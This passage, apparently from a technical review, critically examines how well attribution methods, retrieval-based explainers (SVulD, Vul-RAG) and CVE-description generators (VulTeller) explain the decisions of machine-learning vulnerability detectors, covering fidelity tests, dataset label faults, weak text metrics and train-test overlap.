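Retraining helped GradCAM, DeepLift and GNN-LRP, which compute their scores from the network's internal values, highlight fixing lines better. It did not help GNNExplainer or PGExplainer, which try out masks. On the other two classifiers, most explainers also covered more of the fixing lines, though DeepLift was the main exception. On ReVeal, every explainer covered fewer of the triggering lines. The copy in the SARD example appears in both the vulnerable and the patched version, so a classifier trained on such pairs cannot tell them apart by the copy alone.

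Fidelity fell for all five explainers, including those that covered more of the fixing lines. Cheng and colleagues conclude that masking tests are unsuitable for vulnerability classifiers. But retraining may not have made ReVeal rely more on the fixing lines. Masking those lines lowered its output by 0.179 before retraining and by 0.154 afterwards. The effect of masking them grew for IVDetect, from 0.214 to 0.297, and for the sequence classifier TokenLSTM, from 0.527 to 0.590. For these two, masking and most of the highlights both suggest that the classifier relied more on the fixing lines after retraining.

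### LineVul's highlights and the flaws in Big-Vul

Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, measured how well attributions match the flawed lines in transformers. For each line l, let r_l be the attribution score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let g_l be 1 if the line is flawed and 0 otherwise. Their measure is

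alignment = Σ_l min(r_l, g_l) / Σ_l max(r_l, g_l).

It is 1 if the flawed lines have full scores and all others have none. Vulnerable functions that the classifier misses count as 0.

LineVul reached an F1 of 0.91 on Big-Vul, but its alignment was only 0.09 to 0.12, depending on the attribution method. When trained on the Devign dataset instead, it had an F1 of 0.11 on the same test and an alignment of 0.09 to 0.13. The two classifiers thus had almost the same alignment despite very different F1 scores. Giving every line a full score would yield an alignment of about 0.07, because about 7% of the lines in a typical vulnerable function in Big-Vul are flawed.

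Part of the mismatch arises because the classifiers read at most 510 tokens of code, and 426 of the 1,055 vulnerable test functions were longer. If the flaw came after that limit, no attribution method could have highlighted it.

Pintore and colleagues suspect that learned associations explain much of the rest. In one function, an unsafe call to `strcpy` causes the flaw, but CodeBERT, trained on Devign, gave a high score to a call to `memcpy`. Of the 10,018 vulnerable functions in Devign, 766 contain `memcpy` and 36 contain `strcpy`. The suspicion is reasonable, but confirming it would also require the counts for harmless functions, where `memcpy` may be just as common.

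Al Debeyan and colleagues also applied integrated gradients to LineVul on Big-Vul and got a much higher figure. In the 937 functions that LineVul correctly flagged, 62% of the flawed lines contributed to the flag. They counted a line as contributing if its total score was above zero, which would be true of about half the lines even if the scores were random. Their count also doesn't penalize highlighting harmless lines. If a method gives full scores to ten lines, including the only flawed one, it scores 100% by this count, but its alignment is 0.10.

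Al Debeyan and colleagues used the attributions mainly to look for faults in the data. In 39% of the correct flags, at least one comment line had a positive score, although comments don't affect what a program does. They deleted all comments, which left some vulnerable functions identical to their patched versions. Removing these reduced the number of vulnerable functions from 10,900 to 7,716, so the patches for almost three in ten had changed only comments. They also added the patched versions to the data as harmless examples.

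LineVul's F1 rose from 92% on the original data to 96% on the cleaned data, and the share of flawed lines with positive scores rose from 62% to 68%. Several things changed at once, so these gains do not show how much LineVul had depended on comments. Anyone can compare the two versions of the code to confirm that thousands of functions were mislabelled, even if the attribution is inaccurate.

### Two reasons why a highlight may miss the flaw

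Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, found many semicolons, brackets and equality signs among the tokens highlighted for VulDeePecker, an early classifier. They took this as a sign that it had learned peculiarities of its training data, but poor attribution could produce the same highlights. When a highlight misses the flaw, either the attribution method misreported what the classifier used, or the classifier used something other than the flaw.

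The experiments with Coca suggest that irrelevant highlights come from both the classifier and the explainer. Cao and colleagues retrained ReVeal with extra copies of each function that did the same thing but were written differently, for example with new variable names or with `while` loops instead of `for` loops. With the explainer unchanged, the share of highlighted statements relevant to the flaw rose from 36% to 50%, so the classifier had been part of the problem. On the same retrained classifier, GNNExplainer's share was only 23%, so the choice of explainer mattered too.

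A highlight's closer match with the flaw does not make it more faithful to what the classifier used. Kalouptsoglou, Siavvas and Ampatzoglou trained a model to output the vulnerable lines directly, and on Big-Vul it located them better than a method based on explaining a classifier. Such a model is a sensible choice for finding the flaw, but its output does not explain a separate classifier's decision.

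Researchers need to test an attribution method on a classifier whose decisions they can already explain. For example, they could put an unusual variable name in every vulnerable training function and in no harmless one, confirm that the trained classifier stops flagging those functions when the variable is renamed, and then check whether the method highlights the name. Pintore and colleagues recommend choosing attribution methods by tests with known answers, so that researchers don't mistake the method's errors for the classifier's.

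Simpler checks can rule out some methods. On one piece of code, Warnecke and colleagues found that integrated gradients highlighted a call to `wmemset` as a reason for VulDeePecker's flag, while LIME counted the same call as evidence against it. LIME and two other methods rely on random variants of the code, and when Warnecke and colleagues reran them on the same input, fewer than half of the top ten tokens stayed the same on average. Integrated gradients gave identical results every time, but this doesn't show that the results are correct.

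A classifier can be tested without attribution. Cheng and colleagues took 100 correctly flagged functions from each of six SARD collections and repaired them by hand in ways absent from the training data. In the program that read past the end of its 50-character array, for instance, they limited the copy to 50 characters instead of enlarging the array. The seven classifiers recognised only 10% to 32% of these repaired functions as harmless, 55 to 87 percentage points below their accuracy on the original patches. They had learned what the usual repair looks like, but that was not enough to tell whether the flaw was gone.

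One of the seven, DeepWuKong, could use an even less relevant cue. Its preprocessing replaces variable names with numbered ones, but because of a fault, the same variables were numbered differently in a vulnerable function and its patched version. DeepWuKong labelled both versions correctly at first, but got both wrong after Cheng and colleagues changed the numbering.

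## Explanations retrieved from existing text

Instead of writing new text, an explainer can retrieve a standard definition, an answer on a programming forum or a record of an earlier vulnerability. Readers can trace the text to its source, but whoever wrote it was describing other code, so its value depends on how well it fits the code being classified.

### Looking up a predicted category

The simplest explainer of this kind predicts the CWE category of a flagged function and shows that category's standard definition. In *VulExplainer*, Fu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built a network to make this prediction, using 8,636 vulnerable functions from Big-Vul in 44 categories of very uneven size. CWE-119, the general category for memory access outside a buffer, has 2,127 functions, and the rarest category has 10.

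To stop the common categories from dominating, Fu and colleagues sorted all 44 into five groups, mostly by how abstractly CWE defines them. They trained a "teacher" network to tell apart the categories within each group. A transformer then learned from the true categories and from the teacher's probabilities by minimising

loss = 0.3 × CE + 0.7 × KL.

CE, the cross-entropy, is large when the transformer gives the true category a low probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is large when the transformer's probabilities differ from the teacher's. With CodeBERT as the transformer, VulExplainer predicted the correct category for 66.1% of the test functions, compared with 63.2% for conventionally trained CodeBERT.

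All of these functions were vulnerable, and VulExplainer has no option for "none of the 44", so it names a category even when a classifier has wrongly flagged a harmless function. If it ran on all of SVulD's flags, about 28% of which were right, and kept its accuracy on the right ones, fewer than one flag in five would come with the right category.

Even the right category gives a developer little information about the flaw in a particular function, as with CWE-125 and the QEMU flaw. Fu and colleagues show a CWE-787 (out-of-bounds write) function whose flaw comes from declaring a variable as `size_t` instead of `unsigned`. Reading the definition of CWE-787 might not lead a developer to suspect the variable's type.

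Flaws in one category can also have unrelated causes. CWE-416 covers any use of memory that the program has already freed. *Vul-RAG* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples from the Linux kernel. CVE-2023-30772 arises because two pieces of code run at the same time without proper coordination, and CVE-2023-3609 arises because the kernel miscounts the references to an object and frees it too early. The two flaws need different repairs, but looking up their category returns the same definition for both.

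The journal version of *Vul-RAG* (Du, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such definitions help language models, using its PairVul dataset of 586 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions from the Linux kernel. Four models from 2024, including GPT-4o, labelled both functions correctly in 6% to 14% of pairs when given only the code, and in 5% to 18% when also given the definition of the relevant category. Guessing at random for each function would get 25% of pairs right. The definition could not help much because it describes a general kind of mistake, and the model still has to work out whether the function contains it.

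### How SVulD learns to compare functions

SVulD searches for text about similar code, which can be more specific than a category definition. It is built on UniXcoder, a transformer that other researchers had already trained on code, comments and syntax trees. Ni and colleagues trained it further with a triplet loss, which compares three vectors at a time:

max(‖E_F − E_P‖ − ‖E_F − E_N‖ + ε, 0).

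E_F, E_P and E_N are the vectors of a function F, a "positive" example P that should lie close to F, and a "negative" example N that should lie far from it. The double bars stand for distance, and the margin ε is set to 1. Ni and colleagues use cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point in the same direction and 1 for vectors at right angles. If F is 0.1 from P and 0.7 from N, the loss is 0.1 − 0.7 + 1 = 0.4. The loss reaches zero only when N is at least 1 further from F than P is.

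The positive example is the same function passed through the network a second time. The two vectors differ slightly because the network randomly switches off some of its units during training. In the version that worked best, the negative examples are the other functions in the same batch of 32, and the loss uses their average distance from F.

Ni and colleagues also tried using the patched version of each vulnerable function as its only negative example. This worked less well than using many negatives, although it seems a more direct way to teach the difference between flawed and repaired code. The resulting classifier recognised 51.1% of patched functions as harmless, compared with 60.6% for the version with many negatives and 46.2% for UniXcoder without the triplet loss. Ni and colleagues think a single negative example gave the network too little to learn from.

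The training loss does not depend on what is wrong with a function, which is awkward for retrieval. If two functions that lack the same check fall in the same batch, they count as negatives for each other, and the loss pushes their vectors apart. The vulnerable-or-not labels also shape the vectors, but they do not distinguish one kind of flaw from another. Functions with similar flaws may still get nearby vectors because their code is often similar.

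### From a flagged function to a forum answer

The texts come from Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers vote on answers and the person who asked can mark one as accepted. Ni and colleagues collected 55,627 posts about C or C++ that contain code, with 121,635 answers. For each flagged function, SVulD finds posts with similar code and ranks their answers by

score = s × v × a,

a = 0.5 × cause + 0.3 × impact + 0.1 × solution + 0.1 × accepted.

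Here *s* is the similarity between the flagged function and the code in the post, and *v* is the answer's share of all votes for answers to that post. Each term in *a* is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if not. If an answer states the cause and a solution but no impact, and the asker accepted it, then *a* = 0.7.

Suppose that a search for the QEMU function returns the three posts below. All the numbers are invented.

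| Subject of the post | s | Votes for the answer | v | The answer contains | a | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong bytes from an I2C sensor | 0.90 | 30 of 40 | 0.75 | Solution, accepted | 0.2 | 0.135 |
| Array index past the end | 0.60 | 60 of 100 | 0.60 | Cause, solution, accepted | 0.7 | 0.252 |
| Crash after freeing memory | 0.40 | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | Cause, impact, solution | 0.9 | 0.360 |

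The answer about freed memory ranks first because of its vote share, although its code is the least similar and it describes a different flaw. It is the only answer to its post, so a single vote gives it v = 1, while the answer about the array index gets 0.6 for sixty votes. If every answer had the same vote share, the one about the array index would rank first, with 0.42 against 0.36.

The weights can also override similarity. An answer that states no cause has an a of at most 0.5. With equal vote shares, an answer with all four features and a similarity of 0.45 would outrank any answer without a cause whose similarity is 0.85. This may be the right priority when all the retrieved posts concern the same flaw, because developers most need to know the cause. Otherwise, the formula can favour a thorough explanation of the wrong problem. Ni and colleagues chose the weights to reflect their own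 priorities and did not test alternatives.

The last step shortens the answer. BERT, an older language model, receives the answer and three questions, about the root cause, the impact and the solution. For each question, it selects a passage in the answer by outputting the positions of the first and last words. Ni and colleagues trained it on 1,678 hand-labelled examples, including questions that the text does not answer, so that it could learn to return nothing in those cases. Causes were more than twice as common as impacts in these examples. Because the model only selects passages, it cannot add claims that are not in the answer, but it also cannot adapt the answer to the flagged function, for instance by replacing the forum user's variable names with the function's own.

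### A tcpdump flaw and a beginner's array

Ni and colleagues motivate their method by pairing a real vulnerability with a forum post. The vulnerability, CVE-2017-12894, is an out-of-bounds read in tcpdump, a program that captures and displays network traffic. An `if` statement fails to check the length of an address before the function uses it. In the forum post, a beginner's program for recording basketball results creates two three-element arrays, `teams` and `wonGames`, and then runs a loop four times, so the last pass goes beyond the end of both. The accepted answer says that the index reaches 3, although the last valid index is 2, and recommends changing the 4 in the loop to a 3 or making the arrays larger.

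Both programs access memory beyond the end of a buffer because nothing limits the access to the buffer's size. A developer who has overlooked this possibility in tcpdump might see it after reading the answer, and the beginner's program is much easier to follow than a network tool.

However, the post leaves out most of what makes the tcpdump flaw a vulnerability. The beginner's loop has a wrong constant, so it goes out of bounds on every run, whatever the user types, and the program crashes. The tcpdump flaw depends on the length of the data, and because tcpdump reads network traffic, an attacker may send data that triggers the flaw deliberately. The beginner can fix the loop by changing a 4 to a 3, but tcpdump needs a check on the length of the data. A larger array would not help if the data could still be shorter than the function expects.

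SVulD would probably also retrieve the same post for the patched version of the tcpdump function, which differs only slightly from the vulnerable one and so probably has a similar vector. If the classifier flagged the patched version, a developer would then read about an array index going out of bounds next to code that already checks the length. SVulD's retrieval compares the code as a whole and doesn't check whether the particular mistake is present.

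### Which encoder does the searching

Ni and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the similarity s comes from plain UniXcoder or from SVulD's trained encoder. With plain UniXcoder, the search does not use the classifier, so the answers carry no information about why the classifier flagged the code.

With SVulD's own encoder, the classifier and the answers are linked, but only loosely, because cosine similarity and the label use the vector differently. Suppose each vector z has only three numbers and the final layer flags a function if w·z is positive, with w = (1, 0, 0). Only the first number then affects the label, while cosine similarity uses all three.

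| Code | Vector z | w·z | Label | Cosine similarity to the flagged function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged function | (2, 6, 3) | 2 | Vulnerable | 1.00 |
| Code in post A | (−2, 6, 3) | −2 | Not vulnerable | 0.84 |
| Code in post B | (2, 3, −6) | 2 | Vulnerable | 0.08 |

The search would rank post A above post B, even though the classifier labels A's code harmless and its final layer gives B's code exactly the same output as the flagged function. In a trained classifier, the numbers that decide the label probably contribute more to the similarity than they do in this example. But even if only those numbers counted, a close match would show that the classifier flags both pieces of code, not that it flags them for the same reason.

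SVulD learned to classify from Big-Vul, without using the forum posts. Retrieving functions from the classifier's training data would link the explanations more closely to its decisions, since those functions helped to form them.

### Retrieval before the verdict

Vul-RAG, by contrast, searches first and uses the retrieved text to help decide the label. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model receives retrieved documents along with its task. Vul-RAG searches records of earlier vulnerabilities, which Du and colleagues made from 2,317 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions in the Linux kernel.

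For each pair, GPT-3.5 received both versions of the code, their differences and the CVE description, and explained why the change was necessary. It then condensed the explanation into a cause and a fix. A separate step summarised what the function does. The final step removed names from the cause and the fix, so that "without &dev->ref initialization" became "without proper reference counter initialization". The resulting text can apply to other functions, although it was written by a language model rather than a person.

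When Vul-RAG examines a new function, a language model first summarises its purpose and its behaviour. The system then runs three searches, using the code, the purpose and the behaviour. Each search returns the ten records that share the most words with the query, with rare words counting for more. To combine the lists, Vul-RAG gives each record the score

1/r_code + 1/r_purpose + 1/r_behaviour,

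where r is the record's position in each list, and a record missing from a list gets nothing for it. A record in second place on all three lists scores 1.5 and comes ahead of one that is first for purpose, fourth for behaviour and absent from the third list, which scores 1.25.

The searches by purpose and behaviour can find matches that comparing code misses. Du and colleagues give the example of CVE-2023-1989, a flaw in a function that removes a Bluetooth device. Searching by code alone found another Bluetooth function that used many of the same objects but had a different flaw. The combined search found a function that removes a hardware monitor. Both removal functions free the device's data while unfinished tasks may still use it.

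The language model then checks the records one by one to see whether the new function contains the cause and the fix that each describes. Vul-RAG labels the function vulnerable as soon as it finds a record whose cause is present and whose fix is not. If it finds none, it labels the function harmless. SVulD's retrieval does not check for the fix, which a patched function should contain.

The record that triggers a positive label in Vul-RAG contributes to that label. Without it, the system would have moved on to the next record and might have ended with a different label. This link is stronger than SVulD's with either encoder. The record still may not give the model's reason, because the model may have answered "yes" because of something else in the code.

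Retrieved text can be very useful when the match is good. Du and colleagues ran Vul-RAG on 1,568 functions in Linux 6.9.6 and received 34 warnings, 10 of which were previously unknown bugs. Six of those bugs now have CVE numbers. In one of the six, the function `switchtec_ntb_remove` frees a data structure that a scheduled task may still use. The retrieved record, from CVE-2023-30772, described the same cause and contained advice to cancel pending work first. Du and colleagues based patches for all six bugs on the retrieved fixes, and the kernel's developers accepted them.

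On PairVul, the results are much weaker. With Vul-RAG, the four language models labelled both functions correctly in 26% to 32% of pairs, up from 6% to 14% without it. The scores without Vul-RAG were so low because the models mostly gave both functions in a pair the same label. The share of individual functions they labelled correctly rose less, from 50–52% to 58–61%.

Kaniewski, Schmidt and Heer (2026), in *Revisiting Vul-RAG*, repeated the experiment with freely downloadable models and got at most 29% of pairs right. Newer and larger models brought little improvement, and a model with 4 billion parameters did as well as a related one with 30 billion. Kaniewski and colleagues used the original records, written by GPT-3.5, throughout, so the quality of those records may limit the results. They leave open whether a better model would write better records.

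### Sound text, wrong code

Unlike generated text, retrieved text can be traced to its source. A developer who doubts an answer from Stack Overflow can open the post, see the code it was about and read what other programmers thought of it. A record in Vul-RAG leads back to a CVE entry and a patch. But these checks establish only that the text was right about the original code. Although the basketball answer is entirely correct, that does not show that it applies to tcpdump.

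Poor matches are common even when the search covers flaws from the same project. Du and colleagues examined 60 of Vul-RAG's errors, half of them missed vulnerabilities and half false alarms. They sorted them by cause:

| Cause of the error | Missed vulnerabilities | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant record exists | 18 | – |
| The search returned irrelevant records | 5 | 19 |
| The record is too vague | 7 | – |
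| The function uses a different fix from the one on record | – | 11 |

In 18 of the 30 misses, the collection held nothing relevant, so no search method could have helped. Stack Overflow is larger, but people post there about problems they notice, such as crashes and wrong output. A missing permission check usually causes neither, so the forum may contain little about such flaws. Ni and colleagues also attribute most of the complaints in their user study to gaps in their collection. For the functions concerned, the most similar code in the collection had a similarity below 0.5.

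SVulD could show nothing when the best match falls below a similarity threshold. Developers would then see fewer irrelevant answers, but more flags would have no explanation. The threshold would still miss some bad matches, since similar code can have different flaws, as the two Bluetooth functions show.

Records can also be so vague that they give a developer hardly more information than a CWE definition. Removing names allows a record to match more functions, but it can also remove the detail that made the text worth retrieving. For CVE-2021-4204, Vul-RAG found a record of the same vulnerability but still missed the flaw, because the record described the code only as lacking "proper bounds checking" and didn't specify which bounds. Many of the irrelevant records behind the false alarms mentioned missing validation of "specific values", which could apply to almost any function.

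The texts may also change. The method's public code, in vinci-grape's repository *SVulD*, includes scripts for extracting posts from Stack Overflow but not the posts, which were too big to upload. Anyone who runs the scripts now will collect a different set, because users keep editing and adding answers. Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, repeated six earlier studies of the forum with newer data, and four gave significantly different results. An updated collection might fill some of the gaps, but the same function could then receive a different explanation even though neither its code nor the classifier had changed.

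## Descriptions written by models trained on CVE entries

A generator writes new text about the flagged function instead of retrieving text about other code. To train one, researchers need thousands of functions paired with descriptions of their flaws. Big-Vul provides these pairs by linking each vulnerable function to a CVE entry. In *Learning to Locate and Describe Vulnerabilities*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used Big-Vul to train VulTeller, which marks the flawed statements in a C or C++ function and writes a description in the style of a CVE entry. They believe VulTeller was the first system to generate such descriptions.

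VulTeller relies on another tool to decide whether a function is vulnerable. It receives only the function's code, so its description is not evidence of why that tool flagged the function. Because all its training functions were vulnerable, it also can't report that a flag is false. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding non-vulnerable functions to the training data and writing no description when VulTeller marks no statement, but they don't report testing this.

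### How VulTeller reads a function

VulTeller starts from a control-flow graph, in which each node is a statement and each arrow leads to a statement that can run next. It lists the paths from the function's start to its end that use no arrow twice. A path may revisit a statement, so it can include a pass through a loop. The functions in the dataset have 1,602 such paths on average, and most of the paths have little to do with the flaw.

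VulTeller chooses among the paths using taint analysis, which traces data that an attacker might control. The data start at a source and can do damage at a sink. VulTeller treats every parameter and variable as a source and every function call as a sink. A sanitizer is a statement that makes the data safe, for example by checking a length. The analysis reports a taint flow if the data can reach a sink without passing a sanitizer or a statement that changes the variable. In the Linux kernel, for instance, `get_user` may fetch a number supplied by a user, and `memcpy` may then copy that many bytes without a check.

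VulTeller ranks each path by the number of taint flows it contains. A flow counts only if all its statements occur on the path in the right order, though other statements may come between them. Zhang and colleagues give an example with four taint flows, written as sequences of statement numbers: 1–8, 1–3–4–8, 2–3–4–8–9 and 2–3–5–6.

| Path | Taint flows it contains | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
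| 1–2–3–4–2–8–9 | 1–8, 1–3–4–8, 2–3–4–8–9 | 3 | Rank 1 |
| 1–2–3–5–6–2–8–9 | 1–8, 2–3–5–6 | 2 | Rank 2 |
| 1–2–8–9 | 1–8 | 1 | Rank 3 |
| 1–2–3–5–7–9 | None | 0 | Dropped |

The example keeps three paths, while VulTeller keeps ten. Counting whole flows rather than single statements makes it harder for a path to rank highly just because it is long. The ranking would make no difference for the QEMU function, because it has no branches and therefore only one path, and because its flaw lies in an array read, which is not a function call and so not a sink.

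A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that reads a sequence step by step and carries a summary forward, then reads each chosen path in both directions. This gives every statement a vector h that reflects what comes before and after it on the path. VulTeller combines this vector with the path's rank r:

h′ = σ(W[h; 1/r] + b)

W and b are learned weights, and [h; 1/r] is the vector h with 1/r appended. The appended value is 1 for the top path and 0.1 for the tenth, so the network can learn to give less weight to low-ranking paths. If a statement lies on several paths, VulTeller takes the largest value at each position across the statement's vectors.

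Two components use the resulting vectors. A small classifier, the locator, estimates the probability that each statement is flawed and marks those above 0.1. The description generator, another GRU, writes one word at a time. Before each word, an attention mechanism weights the statements by their relevance at that point, and the generator then picks the most probable next word. It writes at most 50 words.

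The locator and the generator use the same encoder design, but Zhang and colleagues trained them as separate models, and the generator does not receive the statements the locator marked. A developer who sees a marked line beside a description may assume that the description explains that line, but it may concern something else in the function.

### VulTeller's results

The dataset contains 10,811 vulnerable functions from 293 projects. Zhang and colleagues kept the first two sentences of each CVE description and replaced version numbers with "VERSION" and file paths with "FILE". They counted a statement as flawed if the patch removed it or if it depended on a line that the patch added. They randomly assigned 80% of the functions to training, 10% to choosing settings and 10% to testing.

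VulTeller found 55.6% of all flawed statements, and 38.9% of the statements it marked were flawed, for an F1 of 45.8%. LineVD, a graph neural network also trained to mark flawed statements, reached an F1 of 36.0%. Cppcheck and Flawfinder, which look for fixed patterns, scored below 4%.

The table compares the generated descriptions using BLEU and ROUGE-L, which measure how closely each one matches the reference CVE description on a scale from 0 to 100. The rows below VulTeller's give the scores after Zhang and colleagues removed one part of the system, then the scores for the other models they tested.

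| System | Localisation F1 | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulTeller | 45.8 | 46.3 | 58.6 |
| – with paths chosen at random | 42.2 | 42.3 | 54.4 |
| – without path ranks in the vectors | 44.8 | 45.6 | 58.1 |
| – with the parser's original, larger graph | 44.3 | 45.2 | 57.7 |
| GraphCodeBERT | – | 43.9 | 57.6 |
| CodeBERT | – | 43.4 | 57.0 |
| Seq2seq | – | 42.1 | 54.2 |
| ChatGPT, shown a few examples | – | 28.4 | 48.6 |

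Taint analysis is the most important part of VulTeller. With random paths instead of those chosen by taint analysis, its descriptions scored about the same as those of Seq2seq, an older kind of network that reads the function as a plain sequence of tokens. GraphCodeBERT, whose original training data included no C or C++, came within 2.4 BLEU points of the full VulTeller system.

Zhang and colleagues also asked six people with two to five years of experience in software security to rate descriptions of 100 test functions from 1 to 7. Each description's score was the median of three people's ratings. VulTeller averaged 4.42, GraphCodeBERT 4.05 and Seq2seq 3.66. VulTeller's lead over GraphCodeBERT was statistically significant (p = 0.028). Of VulTeller's 100 descriptions, 36 scored at least 6 and 33 scored 3 or less.

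The raters judged how similar in meaning each description was to the CVE description, so they could recognise correct paraphrases, which BLEU and ROUGE-L often score low. They did not judge whether the description was true of the code, so their ratings depend on the quality of the CVE text.

### What BLEU and ROUGE-L measure

BLEU counts sequences of one to four words. Gros, Sezhiyan and colleagues (2020), in *Code to Comment "Translation"*, define p_n as the share of n-word sequences in the generated text that also occur in the reference. The score is

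BLEU = penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

The penalty lowers the score of texts shorter than the reference. Zhang and colleagues used a smoothed version of the score, which doesn't drop to zero just because no four-word sequence matches.

ROUGE-L compares two texts by their longest common subsequence, as *ComFormer* (2021) explains. This is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If this subsequence has L words and the texts have m and n words, a common form of the score is 2L / (m + n).

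Suppose the reference for the QEMU function were "An out-of-bounds read in FILE in QEMU before VERSION allows local attackers to obtain sensitive information via a crafted request." The table shows how two invented descriptions score against it.

| Generated description | Correct? | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An integer overflow in FILE in QEMU before VERSION allows local attackers to obtain sensitive information via a crafted request." | No | 85 | 90 |
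| "The function returns memory past the end of the array because no check limits the index." | Yes | 0 | 0 |

The incorrect description differs from the reference only in the two words that name the flaw. It shares 18 of its 20 words with the reference, 16 of its 19 two-word sequences, 15 of its 18 three-word sequences and 14 of its 17 four-word sequences. The correct description shares no words with the reference.

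Real CVE entries are nearly as uniform as this example. The CVE programme suggests two sentence patterns. The first describes how a type of vulnerability in a component of a product allows an attacker to do harm by some means. The second gives a root cause instead of the vulnerability type. Guo, Xing and Li (2020), in *Predicting Missing Information of Key Aspects in Vulnerability Reports*, examined 24,042 entries and found that about 71% followed these patterns. A generator that has learned the patterns can match much of the reference description without getting anything right about the code.

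ChatGPT's scores suggest that matching the CVE format contributes a lot to a description's score. *Pros and Cons! Evaluating ChatGPT on Software Vulnerability* (2024) gave ChatGPT a function and asked for a CVE description, and its ROUGE-L averaged 23. In Zhang and colleagues' test, where it also received a few examples, it scored 48.6. The two tests prepared the references differently, so the examples may not account for the whole gap. But a few examples can teach a model how CVE entries are worded far more easily than they can teach it to find flaws.

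Yin, Ni and Wang (2024), in *Multitask-based Evaluation of Open-Source LLM on Software Vulnerability*, found a similar effect of length. They trained several models on Big-Vul to write CVE descriptions. The seven-billion-parameter CodeLlama often kept writing after its description should have ended. When they cut off 100 of its descriptions by hand at a sensible point, its ROUGE-L rose from 36.0 to 61.6.

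Small differences between systems are also hard to interpret. Roy and colleagues, cited in *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* (2023), compared such scores with human judgements of generated code comments. They found that differences of less than two points did not correspond to any meaningful difference in quality, and that BLEU was unreliable even for larger differences. VulTeller led GraphCodeBERT by 1.0 point in ROUGE-L and 2.4 in BLEU, so the human ratings are better evidence that its descriptions are closer to the CVE text.

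### The same entry in training and test data

A single CVE entry often covers several functions, because a patch may change more than one. The original version of Big-Vul, built by Fan, Li and colleagues (2020), has 11,823 vulnerable functions but only 3,754 CVE numbers, according to their paper *A C/C++ Code Vulnerability Dataset with Code Changes and CVE Summaries*. If functions with the same entry are divided between the training and test sets, the description a model should produce in testing has already appeared in its training data.

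Zhang and colleagues split their data by function and mention no step to keep functions from the same CVE entry together. If their 10,811 functions come from at most 3,754 entries, at least 7,058 of them (65%) share an entry with another function. If one of these is in the test set, the chance that another function from its entry is in the training set is at least 80%. So one would expect at least half of the test functions to have a reference that also occurs in the training set. This is only an estimate, partly because some Chrome functions in Big-Vul lack CVE numbers.

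Anyone can check this, because the released *VulTeller* dataset has separate training and test files and gives each function's CVE number. The release omits the code and trained models because of a patent application, so testing VulTeller on a cleaner split would mean rebuilding it.

VulTeller and the models it was compared with used the same data, so the overlap does not make the comparison unfair. But the scores may overstate how well the models understand vulnerabilities. Functions changed by one patch often use the same variables and types, so a model could recognise these and reproduce the CVE entry without working out what is wrong with the code.

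One of Zhang and colleagues' examples shows that models do reproduce entries. A function in MongoDB, a database program, saves a user's command history to a file that other users of the computer can read. CodeBERT instead described a flaw in Keepalived, an unrelated program that did not check for symbolic links when writing data after a call to `PrintData` or `PrintStats`. None of these names occurs in the MongoDB function, so the model must have learned them in training. The text probably comes from the entry for the flaw in `vrrp_print_data`, the function that LineVul and SVulD both flagged. Seq2seq produced almost the same sentence. Both models in effect retrieved an entry about another function that opens a file unsafely, but they gave no link to show a developer where the text came from.

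VulTeller did much better on this function. According to its description, the program does not verify the permissions on history files, and local users can read sensitive information in them. The description is close to the CVE entry's and ends with the same four words, "by reading these files". Whether VulTeller derived it from the code or reproduced it from memory depends partly on whether the entry was in its training set, which readers can check in the released files.

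Keeping functions from the same entry together would not remove all the overlap, because different entries can have nearly identical text. Dixit, Dong and Li (2026), in *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, note that near-duplicates often appear weeks or months apart, such as when the same flaw turns up in different packages. They therefore trained their models on entries from 2022 and 2023 and tested them on entries from 2024. A model that generates descriptions needs a similar test, because developers will use it on flaws that have no entry yet.

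### What CVE entries add and leave out

Much of a typical CVE description is information that the function's code does not contain, which may include the affected versions, the kind of attacker, or a setting that must be enabled. A model trained to produce such text from the code alone has to generate these details without evidence, and they look the same as statements that the code supports.

Yin and colleagues give the example of an Android function with the flaw CVE-2016-0841. They left version numbers in the reference descriptions. CodeT5+, the model with the highest scores in their comparison, correctly listed three ranges of affected Android versions but gave the wrong cut-off date for a fourth. It also gave the wrong internal bug number. According to the CVE entry, the code "mishandles cleared service binders", while CodeT5+ wrote that it "has certain incorrect declarations". The description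 still has a ROUGE-L of about 82, counted in whole words.

The model's description matches the CVE entry on versions and effects, which are largely stock text, but misses the cause. The example therefore suggests that the model did not grasp the essence of the vulnerability, although Yin and colleagues cite the similarity of the two texts as a sign that such models can. CodeT5+ averaged a ROUGE-L of 74.0 in their test, which can't be compared with VulTeller's 58.6 because Zhang and colleagues had removed the version numbers.

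Even without version numbers, some reference descriptions require knowledge that the function doesn't contain. PgBouncer, a program that manages database connections, had a flaw that let attackers log in under a special account by giving an unknown user name, but only if an administrator had configured that account. VulTeller instead described a crafted login that crashes the connection. GraphCodeBERT named PgBouncer correctly but also described a crash. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models failed because their input lacked the definition of a data type used in the function.

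Most CVE entries also don't explain what is wrong with the code, which is what a developer most needs to know. Guo and colleagues analysed 120,103 entries and found that 94% stated the impact, but only 15% gave a specific root cause and 44% a specific type of vulnerability. About 42% gave neither. *Domain-constrained Synthesis of Inconsistent Key Aspects in Textual Vulnerability Descriptions* (Han, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to extract the same kinds of information and found no root cause in 59% of CVE descriptions. The two estimates differ widely, perhaps because of the extraction methods, but in both, most entries lack a root cause. A generator trained on CVE entries therefore has far more examples of consequences than of causes. If it does state the correct cause and the reference description doesn't, the extra words lower its BLEU score.

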